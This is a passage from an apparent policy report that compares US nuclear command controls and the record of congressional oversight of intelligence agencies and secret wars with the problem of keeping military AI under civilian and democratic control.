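Predelegation did much more harm to accountability than to civilian control. The public did not learn of it until the early 1980s, the first documents came out in 1998, and the government released the text of the instructions in 2001, with parts still blacked out. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had worried that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces. American voters also did not know about predelegation during the 1964 presidential campaign. When Barry Goldwater proposed letting NATO's commander decide on the use of small nuclear weapons, President Johnson's supporters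 portrayed Goldwater as reckless, while Johnson was himself keeping predelegation in force.

### Coded locks

In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe. At one base, they saw German planes on alert with German pilots and American nuclear bombs. A single young American sentry with a rifle was there to keep control of the bombs. President Kennedy came to doubt whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more of these weapons to Europe until there was a plan for locks. Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might try to fire one.

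The locks became known as permissive action links. Each is a switch inside the weapon that blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

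Coded locks spread slowly beyond Europe. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until they had a feasibility report, according to the catalog entry for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The Navy kept them off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War because a submarine might be out of contact when it had to fire.

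Accounts of the Minuteman codes still conflict. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s who later studied nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the codes to eight zeros and kept them there until 1977. He recalled a checklist that told crews to make sure nobody had dialed in anything else. By Blair's account, Robert McNamara, who had pressed for the locks as defense secretary, was shocked when he heard. In 2014, the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, but Blair stood by his account, which is first-hand but rests on his memory alone. Even if the Air Force is right, McNamara had no independent way to learn how the operators had set the locks he ordered.

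### Two people at every step

A coded lock keeps out people without the code. The two-person rule restricts people who need access by requiring that nobody is ever alone with a nuclear weapon or able to launch one alone. In a Minuteman launch center, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second center normally has to agree to the launch. In November 1963, Kennedy approved procedures for writing nuclear weapon safety rules and asked for a summary of the general rules and of the procedures for the locks (Kennedy 1963).

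The rule restrains crews and commanders but not the president. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that some people would call this maximum civilian control. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to fire had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Under the launch procedure, officers verify that an order is genuine but have no role in judging whether it is wise.

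### Who reads the war plan?

Custody, locks and keys concern whether the weapons go off. Civilians also needed to know what the weapons would hit, and they did worst at this. The first integrated US nuclear war plan, finished in December 1960, called for a huge attack on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, even if China had stayed out of the war. Eisenhower told an aide that he was frightened by the findings of his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, whom he had sent to Omaha to examine the work. He approved the plan anyway, weeks before leaving office. When officers briefed Kennedy on it in September 1961, he learned that it would give him few choices. Nixon heard much the same in 1969, eight years after Kennedy's government had begun asking for more options.

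Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb* (2020) describes how a small group of Pentagon civilians finally went through the nuclear war plan target by target at the end of the Cold War. They found dozens of warheads aimed at one radar site near Moscow. No civilian had decided to aim that many there. Civilians had issued general guidance, planners had turned it into required levels of damage, and a computer had calculated how many warheads that would take.

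An example with invented figures shows how much such a requirement can affect the size of an attack. Suppose that each warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying a target, independently of the others. Two warheads then have an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.4²) and three have about a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.4³). A planner therefore needs two warheads per target if the requirement is 80 percent and three if it is 90 percent, so changing one number in a technical annex enlarges the attack by half. The engineer in the previous section who lowered a targeting program's threshold from 80 to 70 percent made the same kind of decision.

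### The accidents in Sagan's files

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested two theories about dangerous technology. The more hopeful one is that organizations can become extremely reliable if they put safety first, train hard and add backups. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where parts interact in complicated ways and there is little time to step in. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear war, so Sagan expected its record to favor the first theory. He found so many near misses that his conclusion was closer to Perrow's.

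Several incidents took place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence of a military site and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them. In Montana, crews hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service worked around the safeguards, and for a time they may have been able to launch the missiles on their own.

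The case closest to AI occurred on October 28. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile launched from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida. Their computer was running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real launch. The warning center learned of the mistake only after the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion. In November 1979, test data again got into a live warning system, at the main command post in Colorado.

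The alarm that caused the danger at Volk Field was itself a safety measure. Sagan argued that backups make a system more complicated and can create new ways for it to fail. He also found that commands had reasons to describe their failures as successes, because an honest report could end a career. Pentagon civilians reading those reports would have learned little about how dangerous some of the incidents had been.

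### Officials who stepped into the chain

The formal controls restrain almost everyone except the president, and senior officials reportedly tried twice to restrain the president themselves. In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about Nixon's state of mind. Newspapers reported soon afterward that he had told the military to check with him before acting on any unusual White House order. Later accounts add that he named Secretary of State Henry Kissinger as an alternative. Schlesinger broadly confirmed the story, but historians have not found a written order, and it is uncertain how many commanders received such an instruction.

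The second case is better documented. On January 8, 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called in the officers who run the Pentagon's command center. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that he went over the procedure for a nuclear launch, told them he was part of it, and had each confirm that they understood. Milley told a Senate committee that September that he was not in the chain of command but was in the "chain of communication", and that he had been making sure everyone followed the existing procedure.

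Schlesinger had a stronger legal position than Milley because he was a civilian in the chain of command, although a president did not need his agreement to use nuclear weapons. Milley was an officer whose job was to advise. He stayed within that role if he only reminded people to consult him, but if he meant that no order was valid without him, he was claiming a veto that no law gives the chairman. In Feaver's terms that would be shirking, even though many people who read about it were relieved.

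Both men's instructions could matter only because a president's order passes through several officers, any of whom might make a phone call. If an AI system carried orders directly to the weapons, there would be no officers in between to make that call.

### Device by device

Warheads are few and easy to count, and no country has used one in war since 1945. AI models can be copied in minutes, developers update them often, and military staffs use them every day. These differences affect each control in its own way.

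| Control | Why it suited warheads | What changes with AI | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody | Each warhead is one object in a guarded place | Anyone with full access can make a copy | Weak: civilians can hold the servers but can't be sure of holding every copy |
| Predelegation | A few commanders, a few extreme cases | Many units act on delegated authority every day | Strong: written conditions, named holders, an expiry |
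| Coded locks | Crews almost never need to open them | Staffs need their software all day | Partial: suits armed drones, not planning software |
| Two-person rule | Two people check that an order is genuine | Two people judge whether a recommendation is right | Partial: works only if they judge separately |
| War-plan review | Planners revised the plan about once a year | Updates can arrive every few weeks | Strong, if each important update triggers a review |
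| Accident review | Failures are rare and often physical | Errors are frequent and easy to miss | Strong: daily use produces far more evidence |

Custody is the nuclear control that carries over worst to AI, because somebody could copy a military model and leave the original in place, and a count would not reveal it. Warheads can be counted, though even their custody needs constant attention. In August 2007, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that they were carrying warheads, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about a day and a half. Once the mistake was discovered, the Air Force could count its warheads, confirm that it had all of them, and trace who had skipped which check. The following year, after this and a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out both the civilian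 head of the Air Force and its top general.

Predelegation fits AI much better, because every autonomous weapon already acts on authority that someone gave it in advance. Civilians could copy several features of Eisenhower's instructions. He limited the circumstances in which the authority applied, named the people who held it, made it lapse once they could reach him, and went over the wording with the officials who would apply it. The commander in the first section who sent drones after a formation of tanks had no such terms setting out whether the drones could follow the tanks once they scattered. No president could edit the rules for every drone mission, but a defense secretary could approve a standard set and require a fresh decision for anything outside it. The secrecy is not worth copying, because it kept even the existence of predelegation out of public debate for about 25 years.

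Locks make sense for a weapon that spends most of its life in storage. A drone could be built so that its warhead arms only with a code that expires each day. The lock would be safest in the fuze, where changing the software cannot remove it. Nobody would accept a similar lock on a program that thousands of analysts open every morning. The Minuteman dispute suggests that someone outside the command should check how the locks are set.

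How much a two-person rule helps depends on whether the second person judges independently. Suppose each of two officers misses one bad recommendation in ten. If they work independently, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if the second trusts the first, the pair will miss one in ten, the same as a single officer. Nuclear launch officers compare a coded message with a code from a safe, and the two either match or don't. But officers who approve targets recommended by software see the same screen and the same confidence score, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

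AI's constant use helps civilians with the last two controls. Nobody knows how well the nuclear war plan would have worked, because it was never used. A program that recommends targets every day creates a record that reviewers can use to measure how often it was wrong and to compare versions. But reviewers need someone to keep the data and commands to report errors honestly, and Sagan's cases give little reason to expect honest reporting without outside pressure.

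The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) notes that governments directed the development of nuclear weapons, whereas commercial firms lead in AI. Few of the people who build advanced models understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. The organization wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out regular independent reviews of the risk of accidental or unauthorized use, including any risk from AI. It warns that these reviews can no longer assume that a system will behave largely as its designers intended.

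### What is the policy on AI in nuclear command now?

US policy is to keep a human "in the loop". In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised this for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration renewed the promise in a May 2026 report to the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The new wording drops "all actions critical to" but still covers both informing and executing the decision.

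Congress has endorsed a narrower version. In the defense policy act for 2025, it stated that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section also states that AI should not alter how crews validate orders, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The section is headed "sense of Congress", a form legislators normally use for opinions, not commands. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act includes a binding ban on letting AI decide to launch.

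None of this keeps AI out of the work that leads up to a launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that the human in the loop has historically verified and analyzed what the warning systems report, as well as decided whether to launch. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present that information. The president would still decide, but using information that people had not checked the way they used to. At Moorestown, human operators misread a simple test tape as an attack. A better system might have spotted the satellite, or it might have reported the false attack with more confidence.

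The danger does not seem immediate. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI plans, behind intelligence analysis, planning and office work, but they noted progress in using AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, and that the statement was a good place for two leading AI powers to start, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). In July 2026, the Arms Control Association still listed the statement among both countries' commitments, but found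 no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put such promises into practice. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi seem to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, though few details are available. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would cover every target that a program recommends, while the second might cover only the decision to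 start a campaign. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". Until then, the United States had kept separate standards for nuclear and conventional weapons. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, notes that the United States affirms human control for nuclear decisions but only human judgment for conventional force. Most of these promises also don't specify that the human must be a civilian. Britain is an exception. In 2022 it promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI. Under Bessent's wording, a junior officer who approves a list of targets would count as the human involved, even if no civilian had seen the rules that produced the list.

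## What does the record of secret agencies and secret wars show about oversight?

A president's promise to keep humans involved in military decisions helps voters only if somebody outside the executive branch can check whether officials keep it. Congress faced the same problem with spy agencies and secret military operations long before AI. Since the 1970s, permanent committees, legal rights to information and a special court have helped it check on them, and have stopped some programs and changed others. But in most of the big scandals of the past fifty years, Congress as a whole found out from the press or an insider.

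### How Congress came to oversee the spies

Before 1975, a few senior members of the armed services committees supervised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and some of them preferred to know very little. In 1973, the agency's director, James Schlesinger, tried to tell Senator John Stennis about operations abroad. According to *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003), Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!"

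That attitude became hard to defend on December 22, 1974, when the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. Congress had just passed its first real oversight law, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which President Ford signed on December 30. It barred the CIA from spending money on covert action (secret operations to influence events abroad) unless the president formally found that the operation was important to national security and reported it to Congress.

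In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Frank Church of Idaho led the committee. Over 16 months, its staff of as many as 150 interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. They learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had been monitoring messages to and from the United States. The FBI had run a long campaign to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups, and Martin Luther King was among its targets. The CIA had already compiled an internal list of its own misdeeds, known as the "Family Jewels", which helped the investigators.

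The House ran a separate inquiry under Otis Pike of New York, who focused more on the agencies' cost and effectiveness. The head of Congress's own audit office testified that he did not know how much the CIA spent because his auditors could not see its books. Pike's committee concluded that the foreign intelligence budget was three or four times larger than officials had told Congress. Haines (1998), the CIA's chief historian, shows in *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* how badly the committee and the agency got on. For example, Pike once requested every document on a series of covert operations "today, if possible".

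Church had called the CIA a "rogue elephant". Pike at first suspected the same but changed his mind. His committee found that the agency had been "utterly responsive to the instructions of the President" and his national security adviser, and had sometimes carried out operations it had advised against. By the narrow definition, then, civilian control of the CIA had worked well. But democratic accountability had failed, because legislators and voters had no means of judging what presidents were telling the agency to do.

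Pike's report nearly went unpublished. In September 1975 President Ford cut off the committee's access to secret documents, and restored it only after Pike agreed that the president would settle disputes over publication. Ford's side then applied the agreement to the report itself. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the report until the president had cleared it. "The House just voted not to release a document it had not read," Pike said. Somebody leaked the report, and the *Village Voice* published it two weeks later.

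The system Congress built afterward has three main parts. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide in secret whether the government may wiretap people in the United States for intelligence purposes. They normally hear only the government's side. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* explains that a 1980 law required the agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about illegal activity and serious failures. In emergencies, the law let the president limit advance notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, the "gang of eight".

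Pike's fight also influenced the rules. Either committee can vote to make a secret public, and if the president objects in writing, the full chamber decides. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi (2017), in *The CIA's Constitutional Crisis*, note that overseers have mostly neglected this power.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) introduced the terms police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight, which Feaver later applied to the military. Legislators on patrol examine a sample of what an agency does, while fire alarms are rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain to the agency, the courts or Congress. Legislators generally prefer alarms because patrols take more time and effort. If pension checks stop arriving, for example, thousands of pensioners will phone their representatives the same week, so Congress will find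 out even if no committee was watching the pension office.

Secrecy disables most of these alarms. People whose calls the NSA intercepts don't know about it, so they can't complain. Johnson points out that few interest groups follow intelligence and reporters have trouble covering it. Courts are hard to reach too. In February 2013 the Supreme Court turned away a group of lawyers, journalists and activists who suspected the NSA of intercepting their calls, because they could not show that it had. The law professor Ashley Deeks writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that when judges do hear national security cases, they largely defer to the executive.

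That leaves the people inside the program, who risk their careers and possibly prison if they speak. The more of them there are, the harder the secret is to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider independently has a 1 percent chance per year of going public. A secret that ten people share then has a 67 percent chance of lasting four years (0.99⁴⁰). With a hundred people, the chance is about 2 percent (0.99⁴⁰⁰). The true rate for vetted officials must be far lower, since programs with hundreds of participants have stayed secret for years. But the arithmetic helps explain why officials who want to keep something secret start by limiting how many people know.

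With so few alarms, intelligence oversight has to depend on patrols. Johnson counted about three years of scandal-driven investigation between 1975 and 2003, and attributed oversight in the remaining years to routine work by a few motivated members. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) concludes that secret programs require the kind of oversight that legislators tend to do too little of. Patrols can also fail in a way that alarms cannot, because the agency decides what legislators get to see.

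### Cambodia's false records

In March 1969, President Nixon authorized B-52 bombers to attack North Vietnamese bases in officially neutral Cambodia and insisted on secrecy. The bombers flew 3,875 missions there over the next 14 months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017).

Officers planned and briefed each mission as a strike on South Vietnam, and radar operators on the ground then steered the planes across the border in flight. Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa air base, got the real coordinates from a courier in a plain envelope. After each strike he burned every piece of paper that showed where the bombs had fallen and filled in the report with the cover target in South Vietnam. The false information then went into the Pentagon's computers, as American Heritage recounts. Because the cover targets were close to the real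 ones, the totals for flying hours, fuel and bombs could be accurate even though the locations were false.

Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, briefed a few congressional leaders on the bombing. The secretary of the Air Force, the civilian in charge of the service carrying it out, did not know about it. As early as May 1969, the *New York Times* reported that American bombers had hit bases in Cambodia. The FBI tapped the phones of 17 officials to find the source but failed, and the story faded. A year later Nixon told the country on television that the United States had not moved against those bases in the previous five years.

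Knight received two bad performance ratings because of his doubts about the reports. He missed a promotion, left the Air Force, and in December 1972 wrote to a senator, who passed the letter to Harold Hughes of the Armed Services Committee. In March 1973 the committee asked the Pentagon for its records of air operations over Cambodia, and received a report that listed no B-52 attacks before May 1970. Hughes had reason to doubt the report only because of Knight. In July he asked a general about earlier attacks. The general had commanded the air forces in Vietnam and now needed the Senate's approval for promotion. He asked to answer in private, and then confirmed the bombing.

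Very little happened to anyone responsible. Time reported that Melvin Laird, the defense secretary at the time, denied approving any falsification until the committee released a November 1969 memo showing that he had. The former chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued that there was no intent to deceive, because the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. Kissinger told senators that the United States had bombed North Vietnamese in Cambodia and that this was "not a bombing of Cambodia". Military records and eyewitnesses contradict that claim, according to The Intercept (2023). The House Judiciary Committee left the false records out of its articles of impeachment against Nixon.

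The case matters for AI because replaying a program's decisions is only useful if the records are accurate. If somebody has entered a false location, the replay will repeat it. Overseers need at least one other record, kept by people outside the command that carried out the strike.

### Iran-Contra

In the 1980s the Reagan administration backed the contras, rebels who were fighting the Marxist government of Nicaragua. Congress restricted this support through a series of laws, the Boland Amendments. The strictest, passed in October 1984, barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency involved in intelligence from helping the contras fight. Staff at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, kept helping them anyway. They raised money from private donors and foreign governments, set up a supply network that they called "the Enterprise", and later added profits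 from secret arms sales to Iran. When Reagan approved arms sales to Iran in January 1986, he told the CIA not to inform Congress.

When rumors of the network reached the intelligence committees, their leaders asked about it, as overseers should. The officials who had designed it denied to their faces that it existed. Johnson thinks later overseers learned from this to put suspects under oath and to check even sworn answers.

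The Iran-Contra affair became public in the autumn of 1986. Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a plane carrying supplies to the Contra rebels and captured an American crew member, and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran a few weeks later. Congress held long public hearings, and an independent prosecutor won 11 convictions. Appeals courts overturned two of them, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people. The prosecutor also lost his case against a former CIA station chief because the government refused to release secret evidence needed for the trial. Congress responded in 1989 by giving the CIA an inspector general whom the Senate has to confirm.

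Iran-Contra shows that the law had some force, since officials went to great trouble to get around it. They moved the work from agencies that clearly had to report to Congress to an office and a group of private businessmen who, they could argue, did not. A legislature that writes reporting rules for military AI should expect officials to try the same thing, perhaps by moving the work to a contractor.

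### Wiretaps and phone records

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and e-mails of people in the United States without the warrants that a 1978 law required. The administration disclosed the program to the presiding judge of the surveillance court and a few congressional leaders, who could not discuss it with colleagues or staff.

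One of them was Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In July 2003 he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not let a typist see the contents. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He locked a copy of the letter in a safe. Officials could later say that they had briefed Congress, which was true in a formal sense.

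The *New York Times* learned of the program in 2004 from officials who doubted that it was legal, held the story for about a year at the White House's request, and published it in December 2005. Congress then made much of the program lawful through a 2008 act that allowed similar surveillance under looser court supervision. The act also gave phone companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits. Critics were disappointed, but legislators had at least made the choice publicly, so voters could hold them accountable for it.

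The NSA had also been collecting records of who called whom, and when, for most calls inside the country. This program had far more oversight. From 2006 the surveillance court approved it and renewed its orders every few months, and the intelligence committees knew about it. Yet in 2009 the judges learned that they had been relying on an inaccurate description of the program. For years the NSA had been checking new records against a list of some 17,800 phone numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the court's standard. The NSA said this was partly because no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

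In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the records, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden could not contradict him without revealing a secret. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists the court order and thousands of other documents.

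An independent federal board then examined the phone program and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it in its existing form a month later. Prosecutors charged Snowden, who has lived in Russia since 2013, but did not charge Clapper.

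### The CIA's prisons and the Senate's computers

The CIA began to hold terrorism suspects in secret prisons in 2002. Its interrogators deprived some of them of sleep for days and waterboarded three. The agency briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees, but what it told them is still in dispute. The political scientist Amy Zegart writes in *Eyes on Spies* that CIA records showed Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, had attended a briefing on the methods in September 2002. Pelosi maintained that the briefers had said the CIA was not yet using them, though it was. Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right because there was no shared record of the meeting.

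The *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005. The same month, CIA officers destroyed nearly a hundred videotapes of interrogations. One former official told Zegart that he had informed the committees that the tapes no longer existed, but left them to infer why. "I did not say we crushed them up," he said. Most committee members received their first full briefing on the program in September 2006, on the day President Bush acknowledged it in a speech.

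In 2009, after learning more about the tapes, the Senate committee began the most thorough review in its history. Its staff read more than six million pages over several years and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. The published summary, released in December 2014, concluded that the interrogation methods had not produced the results the CIA claimed, and that the agency had misled the White House, Congress and the public. The CIA disputed much of this. A year later, Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual.

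The staff had to do this work in a building the CIA had leased, on computers it had supplied. When the agency suspected the staff had obtained an internal review it had not meant to give them, its employees searched the committee's side of the network. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described the search on the Senate floor in March 2014. The CIA's director, John Brennan, rejected the accusation. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. A review board he appointed recommended no punishment.

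Investigators of military AI may well end up in the same position. A large model usually runs only on the equipment of the company or command that operates it, so the operator can see what the investigators look for.

### Ten deaths in Kabul

On August 29, 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul. It killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military announced that it had stopped a car bomb, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a "righteous strike".

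The military withheld what it knew about the victims, though the strike itself was public. Military analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within about three hours that at least three children were dead, according to an internal investigation that the *New York Times* later obtained through a lawsuit. The Pentagon kept defending the strike publicly. On September 10 the *Times* published a reconstruction based on security-camera footage and interviews with Ahmadi's relatives and coworkers. It showed that the suspicious packages he had loaded into his car were probably containers of water. A week later the Pentagon admitted its mistake.

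An Air Force general who reviewed the case blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law, and the defense secretary decided not to punish anyone. Fire alarms still worked in this case, because the public learned the truth in less than two weeks. That speed depended on unusual conditions. The missile hit a house in a capital city full of reporters while the world was watching, and the victim worked for an American organization that would vouch for him. A strike on a remote village would have had none of these advantages.

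### How long the secrets lasted

The table shows how many years passed in each of these cases between the start of the program or event and the disclosure that made it a public issue.

| Case | Start | Disclosure | Years hidden | Source of disclosure | Who in Congress already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Cambodia | March 1969 | July 1973 | 4.3 | Whistleblower, then committee | A handful of leaders |
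| Iran-Contra | 1984 | October–November 1986 | About 2 | Downed plane and foreign press | Nobody; officials denied it |
| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4.2 | Leak to the press | A few leaders |
| Bulk phone records | October 2001 | June 2013 | 11.7 | Leak by a contractor | Intelligence committees |
| CIA detention | 2002 | November 2005 | About 3.5 | Leak to the press | Committee leaders |
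| Search of Senate computers | January 2014 | March 2014 | 0.2 | Press and committee chair | Committee leaders |
| Kabul strike (civilian deaths) | August 2021 | September 2021 | 0.03 (12 days) | Press | Not known |

Some of the dates are debatable because the press published parts of the Cambodia story in 1969 and the phone-records story in 2006, though officials did not confirm the reports and little changed. On any reasonable dating, no routine committee review first revealed any of the seven cases to the public. In five of them, some members of Congress knew before the public did, but secrecy rules kept them from doing much about it.

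The delays also kept voters from taking these programs into account. Nixon won reelection in 1972 while the bombing of Cambodia was still secret, and Bush won reelection in 2004 before the press had revealed the wiretapping or the prisons. Americans might have reelected both men even if they had known.

These seven cases are not a representative sample, because all of them became public. The table leaves out secrets that will come out later and secrets that never will. If half of all hidden programs became public within five years and the other half took thirty, someone who looked after ten years would see only the first half and conclude that secrets rarely last longer than five. Eisenhower's advance authority for nuclear use stayed hidden from the public for some 25 years, which suggests that some programs do stay secret for decades.

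The sample is also biased in the other direction, because the public doesn't hear about it when an agency drops a bad idea after a committee asks hard questions in a closed room. The table can therefore show how oversight fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Why legislators don't look harder

Zegart's work is the best-known attempt to measure oversight directly. For *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, an essay published about ten years after September 11, she interviewed more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and compared the intelligence committees with others in Congress. She blames Congress more than executive secrecy. She argues that even if the agencies told the committees everything, members would lack the knowledge to ask good questions and the budget power to back them up.

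Only 2 of the 535 members of Congress in 2009–10 had ever worked in an intelligence agency, whereas at least a third of the members of the armed services committees typically have military experience. New members of the intelligence committees therefore have to learn on the job, and for decades term limits made them leave soon after they had learned it. The House has limited service on its committee since 1977, and the Senate did the same until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took about half of a member's eight years.

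| Measure | Intelligence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | 104 (Foreign Affairs) |
| Senate bills considered per year, 1985–2005 | 6 | 118 (Foreign Relations) |
| Senators with ten or more years on the committee, 1975–2008 | 15% | 30% (Armed Services) |
| House members with ten or more years on the committee | 5% | 32% (Armed Services) |
| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | −15% | +59% (Armed Services) |

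The other weakness is in how Congress controls funding. The intelligence committees approve programs, but the appropriations committees provide the money, so agencies that dislike the intelligence committees' answer can quietly go to the appropriators. In 2009–10 each professional staff member on the Senate's defense appropriations panel was responsible for about $91 billion a year. Senator Kit Bond said the panel usually dealt with the whole intelligence budget in about twenty minutes.

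Zegart traces all this to elections. Voters rarely care about intelligence, only about 4 percent of interest groups deal with foreign policy, and committee members can't tell their constituents what they do. One committee staffer estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that "no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on the committee.

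Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The intelligence committees have a narrow subject and one main bill to write each year, so a low count of bills is a poor measure of their effort. Hearing totals omit the daily calls between staff and agencies, which Zegart acknowledges nobody can count. The figures are also old, and both chambers have changed their rules since.

For military AI, her comparison is somewhat encouraging, because most of the oversight falls to the armed services committees, which do much better on every measure of experience and staffing in the table. But legislators learn about weapons partly because companies in their districts build them, and a member whose voters assemble drones has more reason to understand drones than to ask whether the Pentagon should buy them. Legislators who know what a battalion does from their military service still haven't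 learned from it how to test an AI model.

### When oversight worked

Congress did help to end the bombing of Cambodia. On June 30, 1973, facing a cutoff of funds, Nixon agreed to stop by August 15 unless Congress approved more bombing. The secret missions became public two weeks later, so the agreement resulted from Congress's power over funding and from anger about the bombing that was already public.

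Angola is a better example of the reporting rules at work. In 1975 the CIA was secretly arming two factions in that country's civil war, and under the new Hughes-Ryan law it had to brief several committees. Senator Dick Clark went to Africa and came back opposed to the operation. After the press reported details of it, both chambers voted to cut off the money, and Ford reluctantly signed the bill in February 1976. The process took months, rather than years as in most of the cases above.

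Committees have also killed programs that outsiders knew almost nothing about. A staff member told Zegart that senators from both parties had objected to three secret satellite programs over five years, and that two of them were dead. The staffer thought they had lasted "longer than they should have" because the appropriators kept funding them. Zegart adds that the prospect of a hearing can stop officials from trying something, an effect some of them call "the threat of the green felt table".

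The legal scholar Brian Feinstein found in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how federal agencies behave, which is evidence that hearings are not just theater. But his finding covers agencies in general, and outside groups watch most of those and report back, so the effect on secret programs could well be smaller.

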